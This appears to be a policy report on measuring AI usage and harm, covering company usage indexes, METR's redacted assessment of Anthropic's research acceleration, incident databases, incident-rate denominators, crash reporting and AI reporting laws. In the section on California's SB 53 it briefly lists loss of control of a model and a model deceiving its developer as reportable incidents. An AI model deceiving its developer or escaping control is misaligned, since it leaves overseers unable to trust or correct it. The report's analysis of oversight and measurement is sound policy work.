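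### Anthropic's Economic Index

Anthropic has published several editions of its Economic Index, a study of how people use its Claude models. It classifies conversations by asking Claude specific questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal use, according to the January edition (Anthropic, 2026). The labels are therefore one AI system's judgements, and they may shift when the company changes the classifier.

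For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled a single week, February 5 to 12. The sample contained one million conversations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. A sample that large has very little random error, but one week can't represent a year. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) switched to sampling a portion of conversations every day. In the new data, personal use rises from about 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. Requests about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the American tax deadline, as on an average day in May, a spike that a one-week sample from February would have missed.

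The June edition also classifies what conversations produce. In Claude's chat product and Cowork, a product for longer office tasks, 93 percent of conversations produced an identifiable output. Explanations were the most common at 17 percent, followed by documents and reports at 15 percent and guidance at 11 percent. The mix of outputs varies by product, as does the amount of interaction. The median conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, has a single human prompt.

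These results are mostly shares, which can mislead anyone who wants to know how much AI use there is. Suppose medical questions fall from 6 percent of conversations to 4 percent while the number of conversations triples. Their share has dropped by a third, but people are asking twice as many of them. A health regulator would need the total, which Anthropic has but which can't be calculated from the shares alone.

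The figures for software that calls Claude automatically are also incomplete. They include only traffic sent directly through Anthropic, which leaves out customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud service. A hospital system that buys AI this way could be a heavy user and not appear in the figures.

Anthropic also decides what to ask. In August 2026 it acknowledged that studies by AI companies often answer the companies' questions instead of outside researchers'. It also acknowledged that the public collections of chats that outsiders can study freely lean towards casual use. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the aggregate results. This lets outsiders choose the questions without seeing anyone's conversations.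 They still have to trust Anthropic to draw the sample properly, and Anthropic can turn a proposal down.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft have released

OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, by Chatterji and colleagues, appeared in 2025 and covers consumer accounts up to the middle of that year. By then about 700 million people were sending roughly 18 billion messages a week. Software classified a sample of more than a million conversations, so the researchers didn't have to read them. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53 percent to more than 70 percent in about a year. Nearly 80 percent of conversations involved practical guidance, information seeking or writing. The study leaves out business accounts, so it understates the share of ChatGPT use that is for work.

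Microsoft's study, by Tomlinson and colleagues, also dates from 2025 and uses 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot. A language model labelled each conversation once for what the user wanted to do and once for what the chatbot did. If someone asks how to fix a printer, the user is repairing equipment but the chatbot is only giving advice, and a single label would hide the difference. The most common user goals were gathering information and writing. The sample excludes the version of Copilot built into Microsoft's office software, where most of the work probably happens.

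Both samples predate the wide use of AI agents, so they are a poor guide to late 2026, but they are still valuable as baselines for measuring change since then. Google has also published a study of its Gemini models, but Bick and colleagues could not include it in their comparison because its data on tasks are not public.

### Why chat logs and surveys disagree

In their St. Louis Fed paper, Bick and colleagues compared their survey of workers with the studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft on how AI use was spread over the tasks in the O*NET database. Every pair among the four sources, including each pair of company logs, had a correlation below 0.4, which means that one source accounts for less than 16 percent of the variation in another.

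Part of the reason is that logs count conversations, while the survey counts workers. Suppose that in an office of ten employees, a programmer has 90 conversations a week with a chatbot about code, and the other nine each have one about a report. Programming makes up 91 percent of the conversations, but only 10 percent of the workers use the chatbot for it. A company planning its computing capacity needs the share of conversations, while a ministry planning training courses needs the share of workers.

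Bick and colleagues consider classification the larger problem. A task in O*NET combines an activity with its purpose in a particular occupation. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to tidy up a contract is drafting a legal document, and a scientist who asks it to tidy up a paper is writing up research. A classifier given only the text will probably label both as editing. More than 15 percent of the ChatGPT conversations were labeled "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task.

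Generic labels like this cover so many conversations that the ten most common tasks make up between 46 and 61 percent of AI use in the companies' data, compared with 22 percent in the survey. The survey's design may explain some of this gap, since each worker chooses from ten tasks specific to their occupation and can't pick an unlisted generic one. But a worker knows their own occupation, which a classifier normally has to guess.

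Anthropic's June edition contains separate evidence for this explanation. Anthropic surveyed its users and linked about 9,700 of them to samples of their conversations. Managers made up 23 percent of the respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of sessions. Anthropic infers that managers use Claude for other things. An estimate of the number of managers using Claude based on the conversations alone would be far too low.

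Economists have used chat data to estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI, and then checked whether exposed occupations are losing jobs. Bick and colleagues think these estimates are probably inaccurate. If a lawyer's conversations are counted as an editor's, editing will look more exposed than it is and law will look less exposed. A study could then find no link between AI and employment because its exposure estimates were wrong.

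Chat logs are more reliable for broad activities. Earlier waves of the workers' survey matched the ChatGPT data in finding that writing was the most common use of AI. Logs are also better than surveys at measuring how often people use AI and at what time of day, which few people remember accurately.

Usage records don't measure which uses matter most. Anthropic examined 207,049 sessions of research use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. Data analysis made up 33.7 percent of Claude sessions and 48.1 percent of Claude Code sessions, while scientists spend an estimated 27.6 percent of their time on it. But surveyed scientists rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

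The linked survey probably has the best design of the three, because it combines what people report about their jobs with what they actually do. But its respondents are unrepresentative. About 30 percent work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American employees, only 12 percent are women, and all of them use Claude. A statistical agency could draw a random sample of workers and ask for permission to link their answers to their records at every AI company they use. The companies would have to cooperate, which is an obstacle for most of these proposals.

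### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's 2026 visit to Anthropic shows that a cooperative company will let outside evaluators see a lot of internal information, though they may be able to publish little of it. METR was studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI usage. METR accepted free tokens, mostly for data analysis, but no payment.

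*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR describing the access Anthropic gave it as unprecedented. METR mentioned data on each stage of training and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or three times. Part of the evidence was a composite of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

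Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Under the terms of the visit, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. An ordinary confidentiality agreement might not have allowed that.

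The visit also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company announced that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a much smaller speedup, such as 1.3.

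The difference matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

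British members of parliament then asked for the full text. On December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of business in the UK and Ireland, declined to give the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee either the unredacted assessment or the missing information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that he accepted the case against publishing the material, but not against showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

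Byrne's distinction is a good one, because Anthropic's reason is about rivals, and rivals would learn nothing from a document that stayed with the committee. The company may worry about leaks, or about having to do the same for every parliament that asks, but White did not give those reasons in the letter. The redactions themselves may well be justified, since details of how a company divides its computing power between stages of training could help a competitor. Mowshowitz would rather have a redacted assessment than none, but urges Congress to demand the full version.

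Money had little to do with this. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, which would cost roughly $160,000 at $300,000 a year including overheads. A grant ten times as large would not have restored any redacted lines. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since proposed to publish some internal figures regularly, covering how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It also plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures. This would help, although Anthropic would still decide how much of what they learn becomes public.

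### The Generative AI Intensity Index

An alternative is to ask every large provider for the same few totals. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index, an idea it credits to the policy group SeedAI. The index would measure how heavily each industry and region uses generative AI, which business surveys can't do with yes-or-no questions.

It would start from the meters that providers already run for billing. Each provider would convert its usage into a common unit, the Normalized Token Equivalent (NTE), so that text, images and other outputs could be added together. For one industry in one region, the total would be

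NTE = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the amount of one kind of use, such as tokens of text from a particular model, and w₁ is the weight that converts it into the common unit. The provider would use customers' industry codes and locations to assign usage to industries and regions. It would then remove anything that identifies a customer and send only the totals for each industry or region. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement standards, could set the rules for counting. Analysts would combine the totals with quarterly surveys and update the index as new data arrived, as the Atlanta Federal Reserve does with its running estimate of economic growth.

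Figures from these records could appear within weeks, and businesses would have no new forms to fill in. If use by law firms rose suddenly, a state might look at training for paralegals. A city's electricity supplier might treat a cluster of heavy users there as a warning.

The index depends heavily on its weights, which Brookings leaves for later. Suppose a design studio uses 50 million tokens of text and 10,000 images in a month. If an image counts as 1,000 tokens, the studio's total is 60 million. If an image counts as 10,000, the total is 150 million. Neither weight is wrong, but the choice determines whether design looks like a heavy user of AI, and providers that sell images have an interest in that choice. This is another case of the missing definition, and NIST would have to settle the weights before anyone could interpret the index.

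#### Tokens as a measure of value and risk

Anthropic's data allow a partial test of whether tokens track the value of work. On average they do, since work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations use about twice as many tokens as those about tasks from the worst-paid third. But individual occupations can be far off the trend. Pharmacists earn $68 an hour and statistical assistants $24, yet a typical conversation about a pharmacist's task uses only a twentieth as many tokens as one about a statistical assistant's task. Building an app takes at least 15 times as many tokens as a typical explanation. An index based on tokens would therefore give most weight to programming and very little to a pharmacist checking whether two drugs interact.

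Wages are only a rough stand-in for value, and Anthropic did not adjust the token counts to account for which model people used. Even so, the difference is too large for the index to be read as a measure of economic benefit.

Tokens are worse as a measure of risk. A one-line question about a child's dose of painkiller may use 300 tokens, while an agent that reorganises a photo collection uses a million. If more people organise their photos, the index rises but the opportunities for serious harm hardly change. Counts of requests or completed tasks in each category of use would be better for calculating incident rates.

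The amount of work a token represents also changes over time. If everyone switched to a new model that needed half as many tokens for the same work, the index would halve even though AI use had not fallen. A model that reasons at length before answering would raise the index even if use stayed the same. Statisticians could correct for this by giving the old and new models the same set of tasks and adjusting the weights by the ratio of tokens used, but they would have to repeat this for nearly every release.

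#### Usage that the index would miss or misplace

A company can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it on its own computers. The developer has no record of how people use it. If a bank moved its customer service from a paid model to one on its own servers, finance would appear to be using less AI in the paid model's usage records. Companies that rent out computing power could report some of this use, but not what runs on a bank's own machines. Business surveys can help, since a manager is likely to know that the bank runs its own model.

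Other use would be counted under the wrong industry or under none. Many companies sell software built on another company's AI model. If a hospital buys such a product for writing up patient visits, the AI provider's customer is the software company, so the tokens would count towards the software industry. An employee who uses a personal account at work has no industry code. These errors would matter less if they stayed constant, but both practices can spread quickly.

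Even if providers sent only totals, secrecy would remain a problem. Suppose two providers supply nearly all the AI that mining companies in Nevada use, and the index puts it at 100 million NTEs. The provider that supplied 60 million can work out that its rival supplied about 40 million. Statistical agencies usually withhold figures like this, but doing so would remove much of the regional detail that makes the index attractive. Sending only totals also prevents anyone from checking them. If a firm buys from three providers, an agency that receives three anonymous totals can't tell that they include the same firm.

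The proposal's main weakness is that it relies on partnership with the major providers and doesn't cover what would happen if one declined. A provider losing customers would have the most to hide, and without its data the index would miss the switch in use it was meant to detect.

### Giving the records to a statistical agency

Statistical agencies collect figures that businesses would not publish themselves, such as their sales and payrolls. Title 13, the law that protects Census Bureau data, bars the Bureau from releasing information that identifies a particular business or using it for anything but statistics. A company can therefore report unfavorable figures without handing them to its competitors or to a regulator. Another statute allows the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics to share business data for statistical purposes only.

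Under this kind of protection, AI companies could send detailed records of business customers instead of totals. If the agency matched these records to the register of firms, as Goldschlag suggests, it could recognise a firm that buys from three providers and assign firms to industries by its own rules. Outside researchers could work with the data too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Letter of Agreement*, a template for research institutions, grants access to confidential data inside a secure computer system, for statistical purposes only. Anthropic's pilot was similar, except that a company with a stake in the results ran the system.

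Confidentiality would address companies' fear of competitors and most privacy concerns, but it would not settle what an NTE is or capture models that run on private servers. It would also hamper safety policy, because an agency that promises to use records only for statistics can't warn a regulator that one company's refusal rate has collapsed. A regulator that needs figures on individual companies would have to collect them under a different law, and companies would have more reason to present those figures favourably.

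Companies must also trust the agency, and the government must be able to protect it from political pressure. HR Brew reports that the data behind the Labor Department's policies have come into question since President Trump returned to office.

Some AI companies already share data with the government. In August 2026 Keith Sonderling, then running the Labor Department, told Axios that the department had signed memorandums of understanding with "a lot of these tech companies" (*Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*, 2026). He named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among those sharing data on how businesses use AI and where they expect adoption to go. His account doesn't establish that a statistical agency has any company's usage records. BLS is part of the Labor Department, but data given to the department's political leadership don't automatically reach BLS statisticians or come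 under the Bureau's confidentiality rules. Sonderling's description could fit either regular transfers of detailed records or occasional briefings with slides. A memorandum of understanding also usually creates no enforceable duty, so a company could stop sharing if the figures became embarrassing.

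## Incident reports and the missing count of uses

AI companies' usage records could supply the denominator of an incident rate, the number of uses. The numerator, the number of harmful events, comes mostly from people and programs that scan the news. The two main public collections are the AI Incident Database, run by a small nonprofit, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The database recorded 362 incidents in all of 2025. The OECD's monitor reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Both collections cover incidents worldwide, so most of the difference must come from how each one finds and defines a case.

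### How the AI Incident Database chooses cases

Anyone can send the database a news story, court filing or other public document. An editor then asks five questions from the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). Was there a specific event? Can the editor identify an AI system? Did the system help cause the event? Was there harm or near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience? Does at least one source support all this? A crash involving a self-driving car qualifies. A chatbot outage that annoys thousands of people normally doesn't, nor does a paper describing a hypothetical attack on a model.

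The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true. To judge the AI system's role, they use published sources to assess whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.

An incident can be almost any size, but each adds one to the total. One entry from 2026 is a $13,000 extortion scam that used a cloned voice, and another is a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people. Editors may split a large campaign into several incidents, but under the guide they should not create a record for every post or victim. A count of incidents can therefore barely reflect the scale of a case like last winter's, when users of xAI's chatbot Grok were making sexualised images of real women and children. TIME cited an estimate of 6,700 images an hour, or about 160,000 a day.

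The total also depends on where the editors look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents added to the database in the three months to July 2026. At least 15 come from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton chose to search its local news for cases that foreign media had missed. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

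More than 35 of the 148 incidents happened in 2025, so the total for that year was still growing well into 2026. That may be why TechRound (2026) and Stanford HAI gave different totals for 2025, 346 and 362 incidents respectively.

The pace of additions has risen too. The database added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, or 36 a month, according to an earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). From August to mid-November 2026 it added about 60 a month, and the numbering reached 1828. The increase may reflect both more harm and more searching. The AI Incident Database credits Atherton with submitting 902 new incidents, against 156 from all anonymous contributors, so a drop in one editor's submissions might look like a drop in harm.

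People disagree about which incidents are serious, which complicates any count a policymaker may want of only the serious ones. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. MIT's tracker uses language models to rate the database's incidents, and the best model did as well as the reviewers after the researchers rewrote its instructions. That result is tentative because they tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents. The low agreement between people is the bigger difficulty, because it leaves no consensus for a model's ratings to match.

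The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the database. It gets substantial support, including engineers, from the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety-science organisation UL Research Institutes. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, has also recommended a $100,000 grant for maintenance. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes a tight budget and rising hosting costs. In November 2025, users downloaded as much data as nearly 80,000 copies of the whole database.

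McGregor, the executive director, doubts that philanthropy suits routine maintenance and is asking firms that sell AI compliance services to become sponsors. Some companies already free-ride on the database by buying Google advertisements that appear when people search for it by name. Sponsors would get early access to the data and direct input into the database's development. Because these firms sell more when clients are worried about incidents, the editors would be wise to keep them out of decisions about what counts as an incident.

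### The OECD's monitor of AI news

Unlike the database, which relies on editors, the OECD's monitor relies on software, as described in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards AI stories that don't seem to involve harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. An incident has led to harm, such as an injury or a violation of rights, while a hazard could plausibly do so. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Finally, software compares new events with old ones to avoid counting the same event twice.

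By mid-September 2026 the monitor held about 17,600 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the database, partly because it includes hazards, in which nobody has yet come to harm. Eight of the 17 newest entries on OECD's *AIM*, the monitor's public page, were hazards. They included a warning from China's security minister, a television interview with Anthropic's chief executive, and two entries about AI company leaders agreeing that development should slow down. One of the nine incidents was Iowa's plan for spending money from a legal settlement with Meta. The AI Incident Database's rules treat a settlement as a later stage of an existing incident, so it doesn't add to the count.

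The OECD fairly calls this a "media discourse monitor" and accepts that news reports cover only a subset of incidents. It also points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but total AI news is the wrong denominator for judging safety. If AI news doubles because of takeovers and share offerings while incident stories rise by half, the share falls by a quarter, whatever has happened to the risk of using AI. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses shares of coverage more suitably, to track how media attention moves between 14 themes such as child safety and cyberattacks.

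The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports the monitor, and the OECD's budget comes mainly from member governments. The monitor therefore has steadier funding than the database, but its software can't phone local sources, such as a court clerk in Kosovo.

### What a 55 percent rise can mean

The number of reports depends on three things:

reported incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

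Incidents in the database rose from 233 to 362, a factor of 1.55. The change in harms per use equals 1.55 divided by both the growth in uses and the growth in the share of harms reported. If use rose fourfold and the share reported stayed the same, harms per use fell by about 61 percent.

The share of harmful events that gets reported matters just as much. Suppose 5 percent of events reached the database in 2024 and 10 percent did in 2025, perhaps because more journalists covered AI. The true number of events would have fallen 22 percent, from 4,660 to 3,620. If use also rose fourfold, harms per use would have fallen 81 percent. The share reported could equally have declined, since a deepfake scam that made headlines in 2024 may no longer be news. If it fell from 10 percent to 5 and use rose by a fifth, harms per use would have more than doubled.

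The same two totals fit all of these cases. Usage figures from every AI company would remove one unknown but leave the other.

Researchers in other fields estimate the share of incidents that get reported by comparing two lists. If one list has 300 incidents, another has 400, and 100 appear on both, then the second list includes a third of the incidents on the first. If it also includes a third of all incidents, there were about 1,200 in total. But this works only if appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. The database and the OECD's monitor both depend heavily on news coverage, so they will tend to include the same prominent cases and miss the same obscure ones, which would make the estimated total too low. A better second list would come from a different kind of source, such as insurance claims or hospital records.

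### Three denominators for AI in medicine

Even with full access to records, someone has to decide what counts as a use. Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, considers this the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026). Santoro notes that almost every Fortune 500 company uses software to manage job applications, yet nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI has shaped. For deepfakes, a use could mean a file produced, a person who saw it, or a situation in which a deepfake could do damage.

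Medicine has better records than most fields, and Santoro finds three plausible denominators there. One is every output of the AI system, including risk scores that no doctor ever sees. Another is every decision in which the system made a recommendation and a clinician responded. The last is every patient encounter in which an AI system was active at all. The choice can change which of two hospitals looks safer, as in this invented example:

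| One year | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | 20 | 30 |
| AI outputs | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Patient encounters with AI | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harms per million outputs | 20 | 7.5 |
| Harms per 1,000 assisted decisions | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Harms per 1,000 encounters | 2 | 3 |

Hospital B's software looks safest when harms are counted per output because it recalculates every patient's risk all day, but it looks worst per decision because doctors there consult it less often. A company that reported harms per output could lower its rate just by having the software produce more scores that nobody reads.

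The choice of denominator also affects who gets the blame. A rate per output draws attention to the software's developer, and a rate per decision to the clinicians and how they use the advice. A rate per encounter mostly describes the hospital as a whole.

Encounters are the easiest to estimate from existing data, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that decided the treatment. A single hospital stay can involve hundreds of outputs, and current record systems can't trace which ones contributed to an injury. Counting assisted decisions seems best for most purposes because it captures the moments when AI could change a patient's care. Most electronic health records don't mark these decisions, but better logging could fix that. According to Santoro, no major regulator has yet set out how to turn counts of harm into rates.

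Santoro also wants rates broken down by race, gender and insurance status. An overall rate of 2 harms per 1,000 encounters could combine a rate of 1.5 for the 80 percent of patients with good insurance and a rate of 4 for everyone else. A hospital that published only the overall rate would hide the difference, perhaps unknowingly.

### Crashes per mile, using the companies' own miles

Nearly everyone accepts crashes per mile as a sensible measure for driverless cars, but the federal regulator does not collect both numbers. Santoro mistakenly assumes that it does, and so names driverless cars as the one field where the problem largely does not exist.

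The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. Under the current rules, described in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), manufacturers and operators named in the order must report a crash if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. They have five days to report if anyone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For self-driving cars, the five-day deadline also applies to a crash that leaves the vehicle needing a tow. Operators of self-driving cars must report less serious crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if their car hit something.

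The order doesn't require companies to submit the number of vehicles they operate or the distances travelled, according to NHTSA's notes to its published data. When NHTSA first released the data, it noted that the manufacturers held this information. The missing denominator is therefore well defined and already measured, but the federal government hasn't required companies to report it.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) asked NHTSA this year to require standardised mileage reports, but NHTSA left its incident-reporting order unchanged. The agency regards the order as an early-warning system for defects, and argues that most of the proposed changes would add to the reporting burden or require a costly overhaul. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give IIHS another chance to request mileage reports.

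Requiring companies to report mileage would probably add little to their paperwork. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) estimates that companies spend 19,208 hours a year on crash reports, down from 31,319 under the previous version. If 100 companies each spent two hours a month adding up their miles, the total would rise by 2,400 hours, or an eighth. Companies with large fleets already log this distance.

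Published crash rates therefore depend on mileage that the companies choose to supply. When Waymo compares itself with human drivers, for example, outsiders can check its crashes against the reports to NHTSA, but they have to trust the company for most of the mileage. If a company overstated its mileage by a quarter, its crash rate would look a fifth lower than it was. There is no sign that Waymo has done this. California collects mileage from robotaxi operators with state permits, but those figures also come from the companies. The companies that publish mileage are also likely to be the ones with good results.

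A car driven mostly on motorways will also have fewer crashes per mile than one driven in a city centre, so a fair comparison requires the distance broken down by type of road and place.

Driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises, are much harder to assess. Private owners drive most of these cars, and NHTSA warns that a manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner reports it. Suppose two manufacturers' systems each have 100 reportable crashes over the same distance. One company's cars send crash data automatically, so it learns of 90. The other relies on owners to call and learns of 30. The second company would look three times as safe because it heard about fewer of its crashes, and it would have little reason to install automatic reporting.

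NHTSA has also changed what companies must report. Until 2025, operators of driverless cars had to report every crash. Now, if another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi and causes $800 of damage, the operator normally doesn't have to report it. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, criticised the new version for dropping some crashes and doing little about underreporting. NHTSA says reports of minor bumps were seldom useful to its investigators. That is a good reason for an agency looking for defects, but because of the change, a fall in reported crashes doesn't show that the cars became safer.

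### What the new AI reporting laws require

Three prominent laws require some AI companies to report incidents. None of them requires a count of uses.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many AI tools for hiring, credit scoring and medical care, to report serious incidents to the national authority. A serious incident is a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers normally have 15 days to report, but only 10 if someone died and 2 for the most widespread cases. The Act also requires them to monitor how their systems perform after sale, so some will have usage figures, but Article 73 doesn't require them to include those figures in a report.

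The duty was due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and member states agreed on new start dates of December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Since Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, companies would have little to report under it until then. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

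California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds: harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The usual deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. From January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary every year.

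New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large frontier developers to report similar incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The missing count matters less for the American laws than for the European one. If a thief steals a model's weights and somebody dies, officials should investigate no matter how many users the model had. NHTSA's crash reports have led to numerous investigations without a denominator, so Santoro's claim that a count of harms is "uninterpretable" without one goes too far here. But a European authority deciding whether to inspect hiring tools or credit-scoring tools first would need to know how many decisions each kind had made.

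It would help to add a line to the form for the number of decisions in the past year. Providers of popular tools would have a reason to support this, because a large number of decisions makes their incident rate look smaller. Regulators would still need to define "decision", or each provider would choose the definition that gave the highest count.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a broader system of adverse-event reporting for AI, like the systems that collect reports of side effects from medicines. Its designers would have to specify which events to report, what information to include, who reports and by when, who sees the reports, and what penalties or protections apply. How much the AI is used is not a separate item, though the reports could include it.

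Gailmard and colleagues would require reports only for a narrow set of severe events and leave the rest voluntary. They worry that a broad duty would discourage companies from taking part or overwhelm the agency with poor reports. This is sensible for finding new dangers, but with voluntary reports nobody knows what share of events people report, so even a perfect count of uses would not give a reliable rate for the less severe harms.

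### Harm that would have happened anyway

Suppose ten million people use a health chatbot, and one in 10,000 people their age has a stroke each month. About 1,000 users would have a stroke every month even if the chatbot affected no one's health. A law requiring the company to report every stroke among its users would produce about 1,000 reports a month and a precise stroke rate, but neither would be evidence against the chatbot.

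If reports are limited to harms that AI caused, whoever files the report has to decide whether AI was the cause. Under Article 73, a provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider has an interest in not finding a link, and it often sees only its own part of what happened. NHTSA avoids this judgement by asking only whether the system was on, so its data include crashes in which a human driver hit a robotaxi that was not at fault.

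As Santoro recognises, finding out whether AI caused the harm requires a comparison with care that didn't involve AI. Suppose 4 in 1,000 patients are harmed when doctors use an AI tool and 2 in 1,000 when they don't. The tool may be dangerous, or doctors may use it for their most difficult cases, in which 6 in 1,000 patients would have been harmed without it. A hospital could find out by introducing the tool on randomly chosen wards first and counting the same harms on all wards. It has to do this before every ward has the tool, because the comparison needs wards without it.

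## How public statistics and safety records came to be funded

Hospitals can't yet calculate the rate of harm per use of AI. American officials have long been able to calculate road deaths per mile driven, but only because someone started funding the counts of both deaths and miles. Governments and industries have filled many measurement gaps like those in AI policy, usually over decades. Private groups often made the first attempt, and steady funding tended to come later, after a disaster or a political dispute.

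### Unemployment and national income

At the start of the Great Depression, nobody knew how many Americans were out of work. In January 1930 President Herbert Hoover announced that employment was improving, and Frances Perkins, New York State's industrial commissioner, told reporters that her figures showed the opposite. The census that spring found about 2.4 million people who had no job and were looking for one. Critics thought this figure was far too low, partly because it left out laid-off workers whose employers might call them back. Over the next few years, trade unions, business groups and economists published their own estimates, which differed by millions.

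In 1937 the federal government asked unemployed people to register by postcard, and about 7.8 million did. Postal workers then visited the homes on a sample of their routes. Their results implied a total of nearly 11 million, so the postcards had missed more than a quarter of the unemployed. Voluntary reports of AI incidents have the same weakness, but nobody has done a similar check to estimate how many are missing.

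The Works Progress Administration, which ran the New Deal's job schemes, began a monthly sample survey in 1940. Its statisticians also redefined unemployment. Earlier censuses had mainly recorded people's usual occupations, so a carpenter with no work still counted as a carpenter. Interviewers now asked whether each person had worked, looked for work, or done neither in one particular week. The Census Bureau took over the survey in 1942, and it has been the official source on unemployment since, according to The Census Project's *FRN for the Current Population Survey 2026 Field Test* (2026). The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) jointly sponsor it with money from Congress.

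National income statistics have a similar history. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a private group, published estimates in the 1920s. In 1932 the Senate was trying to respond to the Depression without knowing how far incomes had fallen, so it ordered the Commerce Department to find out. The department borrowed the economist Simon Kuznets from the private group, and in January 1934 his small team reported that national income had roughly halved between 1929 and 1932. During the Second World War, planners used broader accounts to judge how many weapons the economy could produce, which gave the government another reason to keep paying for the accounts. Taxpayers now fund them through the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

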